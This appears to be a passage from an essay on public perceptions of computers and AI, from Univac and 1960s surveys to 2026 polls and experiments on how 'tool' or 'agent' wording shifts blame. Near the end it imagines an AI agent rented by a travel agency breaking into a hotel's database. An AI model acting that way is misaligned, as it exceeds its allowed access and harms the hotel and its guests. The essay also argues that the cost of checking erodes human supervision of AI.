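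Checking also costs money. If an AI agent does the work of ten accountants but needs nine accountants to check its work, the company that buys it gains very little, and its managers will want to check less. A seller who promises that AI will save a lot of work therefore encourages customers to give up some of the supervision that keeps it under control. A payroll manager in 1955 was also tempted to check less, but his computer's errors were limited to the payroll.

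On election night, the programmers controlled what Univac broadcast. They used that control to hold back a correct forecast and put out worse ones, and Draper concluded that people should believe the machine next time. That was reasonable for elections, where the vote count soon shows who was right. The same habit would be dangerous with a machine whose mistakes take years to appear, because a long run of good results would make anyone who wanted to overrule it look foolish.

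### Did the public believe the reassurance?

In May 1963, six years after *Desk Set*, interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers. Robert Lee, a sociologist and IBM consultant, described the results in the December 1966 issue of the trade magazine *Datamation*, titled *The Social Implications of Information Processing*. He published a more technical account in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970.

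Lee found two views of the computer. The more common was that it is a "beneficial tool", useful to business, science and the space programme. The other was that it is an "awesome thinking machine", a kind of superbrain that can do what human minds do. He called the two views completely independent, meaning that knowing whether someone held one didn't help predict whether they held the other. Many people could therefore admire computers and feel uneasy about them at the same time.

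According to Lee, the idea that a machine could think troubled people most, more than the threat to jobs, because it made them feel less special and rather inferior. If he was right, IBM didn't address people's main fear when it talked of relieving office workers of drudgery. The saying that computers only do what people tell them came closer, but it doesn't seem to have reached everyone. Lee reported that the public understood very little of what programmers did, and that people commonly made the mistake of thinking a computer could solve any problem and was always right.

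Lee's work as an IBM consultant is a reason for some caution, because a company that sold labour-saving machines would have been glad to hear that people weren't chiefly worried about losing their jobs and that their other worries came from misunderstanding. But he also wrote that "we in the computer industry, in our enthusiasm," might have encouraged the misunderstandings. That was inconvenient for him to say, and it is plausible given what IBM had put in its window.

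Martin's study of the ENIAC headlines includes some of the statements Lee used to measure the second view. People who held this view agreed that there is "no limit" to what computers can do, that computers are so amazing that "they stagger your imagination", and that electronic brains are "kind of strange and frightening". The first two statements would have made good advertisements, so a company could hardly spread the excitement without also spreading some of the fear.

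Martin reports that later surveys, from 1971, 1981 and 1991, each still found a significant number of people who saw computers as awesome thinking machines. She blames newspapers, which kept using words like "brain" long after engineers had objected. The surveys fit her explanation but don't prove it, since people might have formed the same idea from films, computer makers' boasts, or watching a machine beat someone at checkers. She also suggests that the idea may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work, which is hard to reconcile with the waiting lists for IBM's machines.

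Another survey suggests that people could get used to computers without feeling in charge of them. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92% of adults agreed that a person can't escape the influence of computers. More than a third thought computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they take more jobs than they create.

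Lee expected familiarity to make people less uneasy about computers. Among people with a college education but no technical training, those who knew something about computers through their work or friends were less uneasy than those who didn't, and people who used the machines directly were hardly uneasy at all. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found much the same among about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, and thought the public's anxiety was a passing phase. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who dislike computers may avoid jobs that involve them. Lee also wasn't sure this pattern would hold once ordinary people could converse with a computer that adapted to them.

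His doubt was justified. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI every week, and Americans are worried about it. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. In its poll, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and put its conclusion in the title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

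So three years after Andreessen called the fear of AI a category error, most Americans seem to have it, at least mildly. This doesn't show that his reassurance failed. Lee's interviewers asked about computers in 1963 and the pollsters asked about AI in 2026, in different words, so the answers don't measure a change. In between, people had also heard Hinton's warnings, used chatbots, read about the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps lost work. Most of them have probably never come across Andreessen's essay. They might have been more worried if nobody had told them that AI was only software, or less worried if nobody had raised the subject. A poll can't isolate the effect of a slogan without a comparable population that never heard it.

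### Does calling AI a tool change whom people blame?

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show the effect of wording by giving people different words at random. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) reported two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they described automated systems under various names. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and, in some cases, how far they trusted it. So when Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other", he may well change how people picture it, even if they learn nothing new about how it works.

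Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the words "tool" and "agent" more directly in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*. They had in mind a portrait made with AI, which the auction house Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. The money went to a group of French artists, who had relied on code shared online by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer.

In the experiment, people read a story about a picture made with AI, then judged how responsible each person in the story was. Some read a version that described the AI as a tool in the artist's hands, and others read one that described it as an agent with its own creative part. Those who read about an agent gave less responsibility to the artist, who used the AI, and more to the technologist, who built it.

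People may assign blame for a break-in differently from praise for a picture. *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, provides some evidence about blame from 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another sat in a car that steered itself, and a third had the same self-driving car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. Every group then had a crash that was clearly another driver's fault. People blamed the self-driving car more than the ordinary one, but less when it had the name and voice. The voice may have mattered more than the name, so this isn't purely a test of wording.

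These results complicate the complaint by Higgins and others that talking about AI as if it were human lets companies escape blame. People did blame the car less when it had a human name. But in the art experiment, the word "tool" helped the maker by moving responsibility towards the user. If an agent rented by a travel agency breaks into a hotel's database, the developer would therefore benefit from calling it a tool, while the travel agency might prefer to call it an agent.
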